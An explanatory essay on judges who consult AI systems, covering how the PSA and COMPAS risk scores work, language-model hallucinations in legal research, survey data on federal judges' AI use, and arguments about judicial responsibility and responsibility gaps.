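# Judges who consult AI advice: who is responsible for the decision, and when trust in the system is justified

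## What AI advice do judges receive, and how is it produced?

Judges in several countries now consult AI systems before deciding cases. Some of these systems estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or to offend again. Others search case law, summarise filings or draft text. AI advice is any output of such a system that a decision-maker may consider but does not have to follow. The law still treats the decision as the judge's own, which raises the questions of who is responsible for a decision when the advice behind it was wrong, and what would give a judge good reason to rely on the system.

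Most of the debate concerns four kinds of decision. After an arrest, a judge or magistrate decides whether to release the defendant before trial, and on what conditions. After a conviction, a judge sets the sentence. A parole board, whose members are usually officials rather than judges, decides whether to release a prisoner early. In civil cases, judges rule on motions, evidence, liability and damages, and their law clerks do much of the research.

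Judges receive AI advice in three forms. The first is a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. The judge still has to decide what that risk warrants. The second is a sentencing recommendation, which proposes what to do, such as a term of probation or a treatment programme. The third is legal research, summaries and drafts from language models, which are AI systems trained on text. A draft supplies the reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself.

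### A score from nine facts: the Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a scoring tool for pretrial decisions in the United States. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropic funder, built it from 1.5 million cases in about 300 jurisdictions, according to the foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). A Stanford Law School factsheet (2019) reports that the researchers chose from hundreds of possible factors and kept the nine that best predicted the outcomes across jurisdictions. They then gave each factor points. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in courts, reports that the points seem to come from logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome. The developers rounded the results to whole numbers.

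Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), which publishes the rules for the PSA, explains that in most places staff look up the nine facts in local databases. Software then adds the points. APPR's rules (2022) forbid scoring by hand because people make arithmetical mistakes. But the points are public, in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), so anyone can work through a case. The defendant in this invented example is a 21-year-old man arrested for theft while another charge is pending. He has one earlier misdemeanour conviction and missed one court date last year.

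| Factor | This defendant | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Current offence violent, and aged 20 or under | No | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
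| Prior violent conviction | None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court in past two years | Once | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed court longer ago | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **What the judge sees** | | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No flag** |

The last row comes from fixed conversion tables. For example, seven or eight points for a new arrest become a 5, and the violence flag appears at four points. Small changes in the facts can change the results considerably. If the man were 23, he would lose two points and his new-arrest score would drop to 4. If the charge were violent, his violence total would double to four and trigger the flag, but the other two scores would stay the same because neither depends on the nature of the current charge. A 5 is only a position on a scale, and a judge can't tell from the scoring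 how many people with a 5 are arrested again.

Each court system decides how scores become recommendations. Before adopting the PSA, it must write a policy that matches scores to conditions of release. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* calls this policy a Release Conditions Matrix. Software such as the *PSA Scoring App* applies the matrix and prepares the report. Researchers set the points using national data, but local officials decided what a 4 and a 5 should mean for a person's liberty. That choice does not follow from the data, and two counties could attach quite different conditions to the same man's release.

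### How COMPAS differs

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product of the company Northpointe, now equivant, and the tool in the Loomis case, in which a Wisconsin defendant challenged its use at his sentencing. It too adds up weighted factors. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) gives the formula for the risk of violent reoffending, which in ordinary notation reads:

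score = − w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × problems with work and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

Each w is a weight that reflects how strongly the factor was associated with new offences against persons in the company's data. The last three factors are scales that combine several questionnaire items.

The judge or probation officer sees a decile from 1 to 10 instead of this raw score. The software assigns the decile by comparing the raw score with those of a reference population, the norm group. A decile of 8 means that about 70% of the norm group scored lower, but it is easy to misread as an 80% chance of a new offence. Deciles 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The agency that buys the software chooses the norm group, and Northpointe warns that a low decile need not mean a low risk if the norm group is very violent.

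The same guide shows how strongly age affects the score. In its example, a 51-year-old man with five past arrests for violence or weapons, the first at age 33, is in decile 3. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, he would be in decile 8, which is high. The company calls such results counterintuitive but correct, and adds that the tool predicts the behaviour of groups, not individuals. The company expects staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases and to record an override, which is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation.

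Sources disagree about how many inputs COMPAS uses. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes a model based on 137 questionnaire variables. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to another article that gave the same figure, objects that most of the 137 measure a person's needs and are not used to predict risk. The company's 2012 guide supports this objection, listing 25 items for the general risk scale and 28 for the violent risk scale. Each scale still has about three times as many inputs as the PSA, and some of the items concern schooling and work, which the PSA leaves out.

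The larger difference is that outsiders cannot calculate a COMPAS score as in the worked example above, because the weights are not public. Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct part of the model from records in Broward County, Florida, and found that scores seemed to fall with age along a bent line, whereas the published formula implies a straight one. They call this a conjecture because only the company could confirm it.

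COMPAS also has a pretrial scale, the closest counterpart to the PSA. A second factsheet from Stanford Law School (2019) lists eight inputs for the version then in use in two Californian counties, including employment and length of time in the neighbourhood, which staff have to ask the defendant about in an interview. The company developed the scale on 2,831 felony defendants from one county in Michigan. It gives a single score for the risk of missing court or being arrested for a new felony, whereas the PSA's rules require separate scores and forbid combining them. In May 2019 the company said the scale's weights were not available, but within a month, in June, it said licensed users and "stakeholders" could have them.

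Neither tool is what most people now picture as AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most risk instruments in use around the world rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning, in which a program fits many candidate models to data and keeps the one with the smallest error. They found one exception in use, at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole, whose system combines many decision trees. Their search was not exhaustive and leans towards the United States, so there may be others. They suggest that machine learning would add little with so few inputs, and simulations give mixed evidence on whether it would predict crime better.

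### From score to sentence

In Michigan, such scores reach the sentencing judge through the presentence report. After a conviction, a probation agent interviews the offender and writes the report, which recommends a sentence in line with the state's guidelines. Since February 2014, the agent has also completed a COMPAS assessment for each report. According to the Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017), the results are meant to shape the supervision plan, and staff do not use them to recommend prison over probation. In the department's newer format, a grid lists each need, such as substance abuse or unstable housing, with a rating and a suggested response.

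Two judges in Kalamazoo County tried this format on almost 350 reports between August 2015 and August 2016. They said it had not changed their sentences and had helped them fit probation terms to the person. This is their own impression, and there was no comparison group. A department's policy also binds its staff but not the judge who reads the report. At the parole stage, the Michigan Department of Corrections allows wider use of the results, to inform both the parole decision and the conditions.

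### Text from language models

Unlike a scoring formula, a language model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text to predict the next fragment, then train it further on examples and human ratings so that its output reads like a useful answer. When a user asks a question, the model computes a probability for every fragment in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks a fragment, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

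Nothing in this loop checks whether a statement is true. A legal citation has a regular form (two parties, a volume, a page, a year), and a model can easily produce one for a case that no court ever decided. False content that a language model presents as fact, such as a non-existent case, is usually called a hallucination. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, collected examples from US federal judges. One judge's law clerk had written a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for a memo on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases in the AI tool's memo were fake. Another judge had heard from a colleague about a transcript summary that included a witness who never testified. Some judges have issued rulings containing false AI content.

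Products for lawyers use retrieval to make invented cases less likely. The software first searches a database of real cases, then gives the model the documents it finds and asks for an answer based on them. Jaitley and colleagues note that other errors, such as a wrong account of what the court held in a real case, are harder to eliminate.

Errors of that sort are also hard to discover afterwards. A risk score predicts an event, so researchers can compare the scores of released defendants with whether the event happened. No such event follows a summary or a draft. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that the legal correctness of an opinion and the appropriateness of a damages award are intrinsically difficult to measure. A clerk can find out in a minute whether a case exists, but can learn whether a summary left out the decisive fact only by reading the record, which is the work the summary was supposed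 to save. An appeal may catch the mistake, but many rulings never go to appeal, and an appeal produces another legal judgment rather than an observed fact.

### How many judges use these tools

The best figures on language models in US courts come from the same survey. Jaitley and colleagues listed 1,738 active federal judges, drew a random sample of 502 that kept the proportions of each type of judge, and emailed them a short questionnaire in December 2025. Of these, 112 (22.3%) answered. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one of twelve named AI tools in their judicial work. 22.4% used one weekly or daily, 19.6% monthly and 19.6% "rarely". The most common tool was the AI research function in Westlaw, a legal database, which 38.4% had used, compared with 28.6% for ChatGPT.

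Northwestern Engineering's announcement, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, leads with the higher figure, but the judges' answers about tasks suggest more modest use. Asked what they used AI for, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen who had just reported using one of the tools. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%. Of the 110 judges, five said that AI informed their decisions, two said they used it to make decisions, and two said they used it to draft documents for filing in a case. The judges reported somewhat more use by others in their chambers. 39.8% said that staff did legal research with AI, though several admitted that they did not know what their staff did.

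The judges surveyed were chosen at random, but more than three in four did not reply, and nobody knows whether those keen on AI or those wary of it were more likely to answer. The reported margin of error, about nine percentage points either way, does not account for this. Only six appeals judges took part. The survey also left out state judges, who are most of the judges in the country, and did not ask about risk scores.

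Judges elsewhere use the same kind of tool. In England and Wales, the judiciary has made Microsoft's Copilot Chat available on judges' work devices. In 2025 a tax tribunal judge there, Christopher McNall, disclosed in a decision that he had used AI to summarise the papers, but not for legal research. In Colombia, Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, decided a case in January 2023 about whether an autistic child's family should be exempt from therapy fees. He asked ChatGPT the legal question and copied its answers into his ruling.

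## What is a judge responsible for when a decision rests on advice?

A judge who consults an AI system still signs the decision, and most people would say she is responsible for it. But "responsible" has several meanings, and a judge can be responsible in one sense and not in another.

### Four senses of responsibility

In one sense, a judge's responsibilities are the duties of her office. She has to hear both sides, consider the evidence and decide impartially, whatever tools she uses.

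Answerability is the duty to explain and defend a decision to those entitled to ask, such as the parties and the appeal court. John Kralik, a retired judge writing in the Daily Journal, a Californian legal newspaper, says this duty is one of the things that separate judges from machines. He says judges make mistakes that AI might not, but they have to defend their opinions in person. Appeal courts can correct them, and they can face charges before a disciplinary commission.

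Whether a judge is to blame for a decision depends on what she knew or should have known, and on what she could have done. If an appeal court overturns her ruling on a point that no court had settled before, she must answer for the ruling even though she did nothing wrong. A judge who decides by tossing a coin is to blame even if the result is right.

Someone is liable if the law can make them pay for harm or sanction them. In the United States, England and many other countries, a person who loses a case generally can't sue the judge for damages, even if the decision was careless. So if the judge is responsible for a decision, the judge must explain it to the person it injured, but usually nobody has to compensate that person.

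### Four things a judge might answer for

Suppose a judge sends a man to prison after seeing a high risk score. She might have to answer for the sentence, for the reasons she gave, for consulting the score, and for the score's accuracy.

A judge is responsible for a sentence because she imposed it. Her stated reasons are a separate matter, since a correct decision can come with reasons that played no part in it. Re (2024) argues in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* that courts depend on their reasons more than legislatures do. People often accept a ruling as legitimate only if the court itself has justified it adequately, even if an outside commentator could justify it well. Re divides an appeal ruling into the legal rule, the result and the written opinion. For each part, a judge can work independently, take guidance from an AI tool or delegate the work to it.

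Deciding the result and writing the opinion affect each other. A judge who settles the result alone and asks a tool only for the opinion may still change her mind while working on the draft. Judges sometimes find that an opinion "will not write", meaning that they realize a result is wrong when they try to justify it. Re expects AI tools to be able to write a persuasive opinion for almost any conclusion in a contested case. If he is right, a judge who delegates the writing loses this check on her decision.

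Judges differ in how much choice they have about consulting a system. The Colombian judge Juan Manuel Padilla chose to put questions to ChatGPT. A sentencing judge in Michigan receives COMPAS results with the presentence report without asking for them, and decides only how much weight to give them.

The hardest question is whether the judge is also responsible for errors in the advice itself, when she did not write the formula or train the model that produced it.

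### The argument that the judge alone is responsible

Official guidance is mostly firm that the judge is responsible. Under the current guidance for England and Wales, the UK Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), judges are personally responsible for any material produced in their name and must always read the underlying documents themselves, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary, *Updated guidance on AI for judicial office holders*. Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, repeated the point about personal responsibility in a statement printed in Today's Family Lawyer's *Judicial guidance on AI*.

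American guidance is similar. Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges*, adapted from guidelines by Judge Herbert Dixon and colleagues, states that judges "remain solely responsible for their decisions" and must verify any AI output they use. Browning (2025), a retired Texas appeals judge, writes in *The Dawn of the "AI Judge"?* that ultimate responsibility will always stay with the "flesh-and-blood judge".

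The reasoning behind this position can take the form of a short argument:

1. The law gives the authority to decide to the judge alone.
2. The advice does not bind her.
3. She can therefore reject it.
4. If she could have rejected the advice and did not, she has made it her own, so she answers for all of it.

The first premise is correct as a statement of law. It establishes that the judge has the duties of the office and must explain the decision, but not that she is to blame for every error behind it, since blame depends on what she knew and could have done.

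The second premise is also correct in law, but non-binding advice can still determine the outcome of a case. Giammalva Bonfigli (2026), in *Copiar y pegar* ("Copy and paste"), an Argentine study of AI in judicial decisions, cites a 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. On his reading, the court considered how much weight the automated process carried, rather than who formally made the decision. If an algorithm largely determines the result, the safeguards for automated decisions apply even though a human signs.

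The third premise is the weakest, because "can" may mean that a judge has the legal power to reject advice, enough time to examine it, or enough knowledge to tell good advice from bad. She always has the legal power, but with that alone she can reject the advice only at random or on a hunch, not because it is wrong.

*The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it* (McCormack, 2026) describes judges whose caseloads stop them from giving each case the attention it deserves. McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, imagines a single mother whose motion has sat in a pile for 14 months and a defendant who has waited two years because nobody has time to read his motion. She offers this as a reason to use AI, but the same lack of time is a reason to doubt that these judges will check what the AI gives them. A tool could still help if checking a draft takes much less time than writing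 one, which is more likely for a routine procedural order than for a summary of a long trial.

A judge may also lack the knowledge to check the advice, and more time would not always fix that. Even with a free week, a judge could not check a COMPAS score, because the weights are not public. Whether a judge can check a language model's answer depends on the question. Re recounts that in 2023 Birss asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the paragraph it produced in a judgment. Birss explained that he already knew the answer and had been about to write the same thing himself. He could therefore check the paragraph at a glance. A judge who asked because she did not know the law would have to research it before she could check the answer.

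Defenders of the official position can reasonably reply that a judge who can't assess a piece of advice is free to disregard it, so she is responsible for choosing to rely on it. This is fair if she really could have set the advice aside. But she is then responsible for relying on the system without good grounds, which is different from being responsible for the hidden error itself. Although she couldn't audit each score, she should have asked what evidence there was that the tool works. The Texas guidelines call a tool's training and testing critically important when judges use it for pretrial release or sentencing.

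A judge is therefore answerable for the whole decision, including the advice behind it, but is not to blame for errors she had no means of finding. There is a good practical case for making one person explain the whole decision, since a judge could otherwise excuse herself by pointing to the software. Blaming her for such errors would not make her more careful.

### How judges rely on human advisers

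Long before AI, judges relied on advice they could not check themselves. Few judges could redo an engineer's calculations about why a bridge collapsed, and nobody expects them to. The engineer testifies under oath, the other side's lawyer cross-examines him and may call a rival expert, and the judge decides which account is better supported. She can reasonably rely on his testimony because someone with a motive to find his mistakes had a chance to do so.

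Probation officers write presentence reports under a weaker version of this arrangement. In US federal courts, both sides receive the report before sentencing and can object to it, and the judge must resolve factual disputes that affect the sentence. A risk score in the report gets some of the same scrutiny. A defendant who can see the inputs can object that he was 18 at his first arrest, not 16, but with COMPAS he can't object that the formula gives age too much weight, because he doesn't know the weight.

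The parties to a case don't see the memos or first drafts that law clerks write for the judge. Clerks do more than research, and Re cites the common view that they draft the vast majority of US judicial opinions. Lat, a legal commentator, writes in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* that judges quite often ask clerks for their views before deciding a sentence. Lat suggests that an AI tool might one day recommend sentences too.

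A judge's private exchange with a language model resembles a clerk's memo more than expert testimony, because neither party can challenge it. The Texas guidelines warn that a judge who takes information or analysis from an AI tool may rely on material that the parties had no chance to rebut.

### The judge's own mind: Anderson and Cojocaru

Courts already have a test for whether a decision that borrows someone else's words is still the judge's own. They developed it in cases where judges copied from the winning party, which is less neutral than most software.

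*Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1985, concerned a schoolteacher who had applied to run the city's recreation programme. The four men on the hiring committee chose a 24-year-old man, and the only woman voted for the teacher. After a two-day trial, the judge found sex discrimination and gave his reasons in a short memorandum. He then asked the teacher's lawyer to draft detailed findings, invited the city's objections and issued findings of his own.

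The appeal court thought this way of preparing the findings justified close scrutiny. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015), a collection of materials on judicial copying, records that the appeal court had often condemned judges who announced a winner and left the winner to write the findings. The Supreme Court disagreed in this case. The city had been able to respond to the draft, and the final findings differed considerably from it. The Supreme Court saw no reason to doubt that the findings were the judge's "own considered conclusions".

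The Canadian judge copied far more. *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al*, decided by the Supreme Court of Canada in 2013, concerned a boy who suffered brain damage at birth after his mother's uterus ruptured. The trial judge found three doctors, a nurse and the hospital liable and awarded about $4 million. He had taken 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his reasons from the plaintiffs' closing submissions without acknowledgment. The province's appeal court doubted that he had reached his own conclusions and ordered a new trial.

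The Supreme Court of Canada reversed that order. Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn't Wrong of Itself* (2013) reproduces the main passages. Under the court's test, an appeal court may set a ruling aside only if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would think that the judge "did not put her mind to the issues" or lacked independence or impartiality. Courts presume that a judge has done her job, and a challenger needs cogent evidence to show otherwise. Copying alone is not enough, and neither is failing to name the source, because a judge can acknowledge a passage without having thought about it. This judge had rejected some of the plaintiffs' claims, changed the damages they asked for and stated his final conclusions in his own words.

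The court then examined the merits and found the judge wrong about four of the five defendants, leaving only one doctor liable. The judge had put his mind to the case, but much of his ruling was still mistaken, so passing that test is little evidence that the advice or the decision was right.

Critics doubt that he should have passed. Mondaq's *Please Don't Copy This Reasoning* objects that the paragraphs he wrote himself mostly set out uncontroversial facts. One copied passage repeated a mistake about a document's date that he had pointed out in court, which suggests that he did not closely read everything he signed. His disagreements with the plaintiffs are good evidence that he considered those points, but much weaker evidence that he considered the rest.

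In the same year, the English judge Sir Stephen Sedley raised a different concern in *Crinion v IG Markets*, another case in which a judge had pasted in one side's argument. A reader's comment on Slaw quotes his view that the main purpose of a reasoned judgment is arguably to explain to the losing side why it lost. He called electronic copying on this scale unacceptable even if it matched what the judge really thought. On this view, a judge owes the losing side an explanation even if she can prove that she thought hard about the case.

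While *Cojocaru* was pending, ABlawg (2012), the blog of the University of Calgary's law faculty, observed that copying from only one party raised an issue of bias. Copying from a chatbot avoids that problem because a chatbot is not a party to the case, but it creates a problem of proof that neither court faced. Anybody could compare the Canadian ruling with the plaintiffs' submissions, which were on file, and the city in *Anderson* saw the draft before the judge adopted any of it. If a judge copies from a private exchange with a chatbot, there is no filed document to compare with the ruling. An appeal court could apply the same test, but it would have very little evidence, so the ruling would usually stand because of the presumption in the judge's favour.

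### If clerks may draft, why not a machine?

McCormack gives the strongest version of the case for AI drafting. She was answering Arthur Gilbert, a retired appeal judge who was dismayed to find ChatGPT's imitation of his style "not bad". She replies that every objection he raises applies equally to the law clerks and staff attorneys who draft memos and tentative rulings every day for judges to review, revise and sign. American courts have worked this way for over a century, and by her account nobody has called it an abdication of judicial authority. She argues that the judge remains the decision-maker whether a clerk or a machine writes the draft, and she calls objecting only to the machine an "aesthetic preference".

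The comparison depends on the judge doing the reviewing and revising. It also depends on the use of clerks being settled and harmless, which Re's account complicates. He reports that Supreme Court justices with clerks and laptops have tended to write longer, more similar opinions with more citations, and that judges in earlier periods tended to be more personally responsible for what they published. Clerks may therefore already have weakened the link between judges and their reasons, and their long use doesn't prove that adding AI would be harmless.

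Giammalva Bonfigli examines three replies to the objection. A clerk is an identifiable official with a duty of confidentiality, whom the judge can question and the court can discipline. A language model has no such position, and if a judge asks why it gave an answer, it generates more text and does not report how it produced the first answer. He accepts this difference but doesn't think it explains why a clerk's reasoning should count as the judge's own. Judges also borrow reasoning from textbooks, which nobody can discipline, and borrowed reasoning becomes theirs because they have examined and adopted it.

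A clerk also knows the file. In *The tool followed my instructions*, Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeal judge, describes a matter in which his clerk noticed that the case was moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide. The AI tool missed this because nobody had asked it about mootness. One case with an experienced clerk can't show how often this happens, and a better prompt might have led the tool to catch the problem. But Schlegel's point is that nobody had to prompt the clerk. Giammalva Bonfigli considers this difference important but not fixed. Clerks make mistakes too, and a judge can check an AI draft against the file.

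The remaining reply is that judges supervise their clerks but will paste in what a machine writes. He answers that this is a claim about how judges behave, and it may be false. Some judges sign clerks' drafts unread, and some may review AI drafts carefully.

A deeper objection is that a clerk understands the case while a language model only produces plausible text. Giammalva Bonfigli accepts that this matters philosophically but thinks it matters less in law. The law requires the person who signs the decision to take responsibility for the reasoning and be able to defend it, but does not require the drafter to understand it. A tool's lack of understanding still matters because it makes errors more likely and harder for the judge to notice.

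His own test is whether others can verify that the judge critically reviewed the advice. A clerk's appointment, supervision and exposure to discipline together make it possible to check whether the judge did her part. Private use of AI has no equivalent. He proposes that judges remove personal data before using an outside system, record the tool, the questions and the answers, check the content, and tell the parties. They would also sign a declaration adopting the text as their own reasoning. The declaration would not prove that the judge had thought about the text, but it would establish who is responsible if she had not.

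The record is the most useful part of this proposal because it would again make it possible to compare a ruling with its source, as the Canadian court was able to do. But if the draft and the ruling are identical, the record can't show whether the judge read every line and agreed or never opened the document. A dishonest judge can also leave a conversation out of the record. Giammalva Bonfigli concedes that no mechanism eliminates fraud and claims only that records would make it harder.

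Another difficulty with verification is that courts can't easily demand it for machines alone. Daily Journal's *Beyond chatbots* acknowledges that the way judges work with clerks has never been fully transparent. Giammalva Bonfigli says that an overloaded judge may sign dozens of clerk-written rulings unread, and that the system has no tools to detect this. Courts may therefore scrutinize the use of clerks too little, so the clerk objection is a poor reason to exempt AI from scrutiny.

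### Two judges, one score

Imagine two men convicted of similar burglaries, with similar records and the same COMPAS decile of 8. Judge Avery sentences one and Judge Brook the other. Both impose two years in prison and cite the offence, the man's record and his high risk. Avery has read the whole file, but Brook has read only the page with the score.

An appeal court would see two nearly identical rulings, and both judges would have to defend the sentence in the same way. Neither judge asked for the score or can see the weights behind it. Avery's reasons describe how she decided, but Brook cites a record he never looked at, so his reasons misstate how he decided. He is to blame for that even if two years is the right sentence, because the man was entitled to a judge who considered his case.

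Outsiders might never find out, because the presumption that judges do their job protects both Avery and Brook, and a record of AI use would show only that both received a score. The hearing is a better place to look, since Avery might ask the defence a question that Brook could not, such as one about a treatment programme mentioned deep in the file.

Now suppose the score is too high because somebody entered an arrest belonging to the man's brother, and the file shows the mistake. Avery would probably catch it and Brook would not. Brook would then be to blame for a sentence that is too long as well as for failing to read the file.

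If the mistake is instead in the secret weights, a judge cannot find it by reading the file. Brook is still to blame for not reading the file. Avery must still answer for the sentence on appeal, but she is not to blame for the error, because she did what she could. If nobody at the company was careless either, a man serves too long in prison and there may be no one to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

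## Can an AI adviser leave nobody responsible for a wrong decision?

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes the best-known argument that machines can leave nobody responsible. The argument is about machines that act on their own, such as a vehicle exploring Mars, so it needs some changes before it fits a judge who takes advice.

Matthias begins with how people share out responsibility for ordinary machines. If a man uses a candle in the normal way and burns down his house, he is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Instructions, whether written or just generally understood, give the user enough control to answer for what follows. Matthias thinks that machines which learn break this arrangement:

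1. A person is responsible for a result only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between different actions.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so its user can't predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. Its maker can't predict this either, because the machine's behaviour depends on what it met after it left the factory.
4. The machine itself can't be responsible.
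5. So when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody who is responsible.

*Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) states the fourth premise more openly than he does: a machine has no consciousness, so it fails the most basic conditions for moral responsibility.

Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and it falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. He worries that learning machines will cause more and more harms of this kind, including some where people feel it would be unjust to hold nobody responsible.

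Not all court software fits Matthias's description. The Public Safety Assessment doesn't learn, and anyone can work out its score in advance. A judge can't do that with COMPAS, but only because the company keeps the weights secret. The company itself can look them up, so the third premise fails. Language models fit better. They are neural networks, and Matthias says that nobody can read what a neural network has learned as a list of facts and rules. People can only give it test cases and look at the output.

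### When the machine only advises

Matthias's closest example to a court is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. He rejects the idea that a doctor should check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because the program is meant for places that have no such expert. He says nobody would need these machines if each one could have an expert to control it.

A court has a judge whether or not it uses the software. She can impose a different sentence from the one the software suggests, so she has the control that the first premise requires, but she may still lack the knowledge. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the concept of a responsibility gap into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. The judge's difficulty is mainly epistemic, which means it concerns what she can know.

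Matthias argues that nobody can supervise a machine that has more information than its operator, and gives a car's navigation computer as an example. The driver can turn the wheel whenever she likes, but she doesn't know about the traffic jam ahead. A judge using a risk score is in a similar position. The score is worth consulting only if it adds something to what she already knows, and she can't check what it adds from her own knowledge.

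But she can find out how often a tool is right. Matthias doesn't think this helps, because a statistic about lifts in general doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't make an error. That standard is too high, since judges have no guarantee about engineers or eyewitnesses either. If a tool is right in nine out of ten similar cases, the judge has good reason to give its advice weight, although she will sometimes be wrong. She can't tell from the statistic which cases the tool will get wrong, but it is relevant to whether she was careless to rely on the tool.

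### Four gaps and one signature

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that Matthias considered only one kind of responsibility. They describe four gaps and argue that secrecy and complicated organisations, as well as machine learning, can cause them. A judge's signature helps close some of these gaps much more than others.

Matthias's own concern is what has been called the culpability gap, in which something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Signing the sentence doesn't close this gap, because it doesn't give Judge Avery a way to find an error in the COMPAS weights if she had none before.

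A moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain their decisions to each other. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who takes a diagnosis from an AI system and can't tell the patient the reasons for it. A judge can tell a defendant that his score was 8 and that she gave it some weight, but she can't tell him why it was 8 rather than 6. By signing the decision, she accepts a duty to give reasons, but she doesn't have all of them.

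Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain themselves to a body that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. The judge's signature matters most here, because it gives the sentence a named author, and an appeal court can review it. But software moves some choices from the official who meets the citizen to people who write programs and analyse data. Suppose a county decides that everyone with a new-arrest score of 5 must report weekly. Whoever wrote that policy has made part of the decision for hundreds of defendants without signing any of the rulings. If local officials wrote it, voters and reporters can at least question them. But the weights in COMPAS belong to a company, which doesn't answer to voters.

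The remaining gap concerns active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm before it happens. Some people don't realise they have this duty, and others know it but lack the skill or motivation to carry it out. The judge signs too late to close this gap, and her signature may even widen it if developers and officials come to think that catching errors is her job. Northpointe expects staff to override some scores, but staff can only correct the errors they can see.

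### Blaming the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the opposite worry, that the human closest to a failure takes the blame for something she had little control over, while people still think the technology is sound. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that showed the water level directly, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Headlines blamed human error, although the designers had left out the gauge and the managers had ignored earlier trouble with a clogged filter.

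Elish finds the same pattern in aviation. A US regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it, even though software now does most of the flying. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the crew. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew these sensors could freeze and had begun to replace them, but not on this plane.

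The rule for pilots closely resembles the guidance that makes judges solely responsible for decisions they reach with AI. By the logic used to certify the autopilot, a risk tool works properly if it produces a score and leaves the judge free to disagree. But a judge has more time and more options than those pilots had. Their plane hit the sea less than five minutes after its sensors froze, whereas a judge can adjourn, question the probation officer or set the score aside. A judge who had these options and ignored them deserves blame.

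Elish studied a few famous accidents, so her work shows that moral crumple zones exist but not how common they are. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public heard about the overdoses nearly two years after the first one, and by then investigators had blamed the manufacturer. She concludes that crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident.

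If she is right, judges risk blame mainly for releasing defendants. When a released defendant commits a notorious crime, reporters can name the judge the same evening, before anyone has examined the score, but they have no event to report when a judge jails somebody who would have done no harm. A judge who worries about headlines therefore has more reason to follow a high score than a low one.

### Many hands

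Sometimes it is hard to find anyone to blame because many people each contributed a little. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it is much older than AI.

Suppose a man in Michigan is in decile 8 when he should be in decile 6. The state compares him with an outdated norm group. The company recommended an update, but in a part of the manual that few people read. A probation agent recorded a missed appointment as a violation without learning that the man had been in hospital. None of these slips is serious or would have put him in the high band by itself, and the judge sees only the final score.

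In Matthias's argument, nobody could have known enough to prevent the harm. In this example, people did know enough between them, but no single person had all the information. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the AI responsibility gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the responsibility of a collective body, such as a company. That seems right for the fixed formulas that most courts use. It is less clear for language models, because even a developer's entire staff might be unable to explain why a model invented a particular case.

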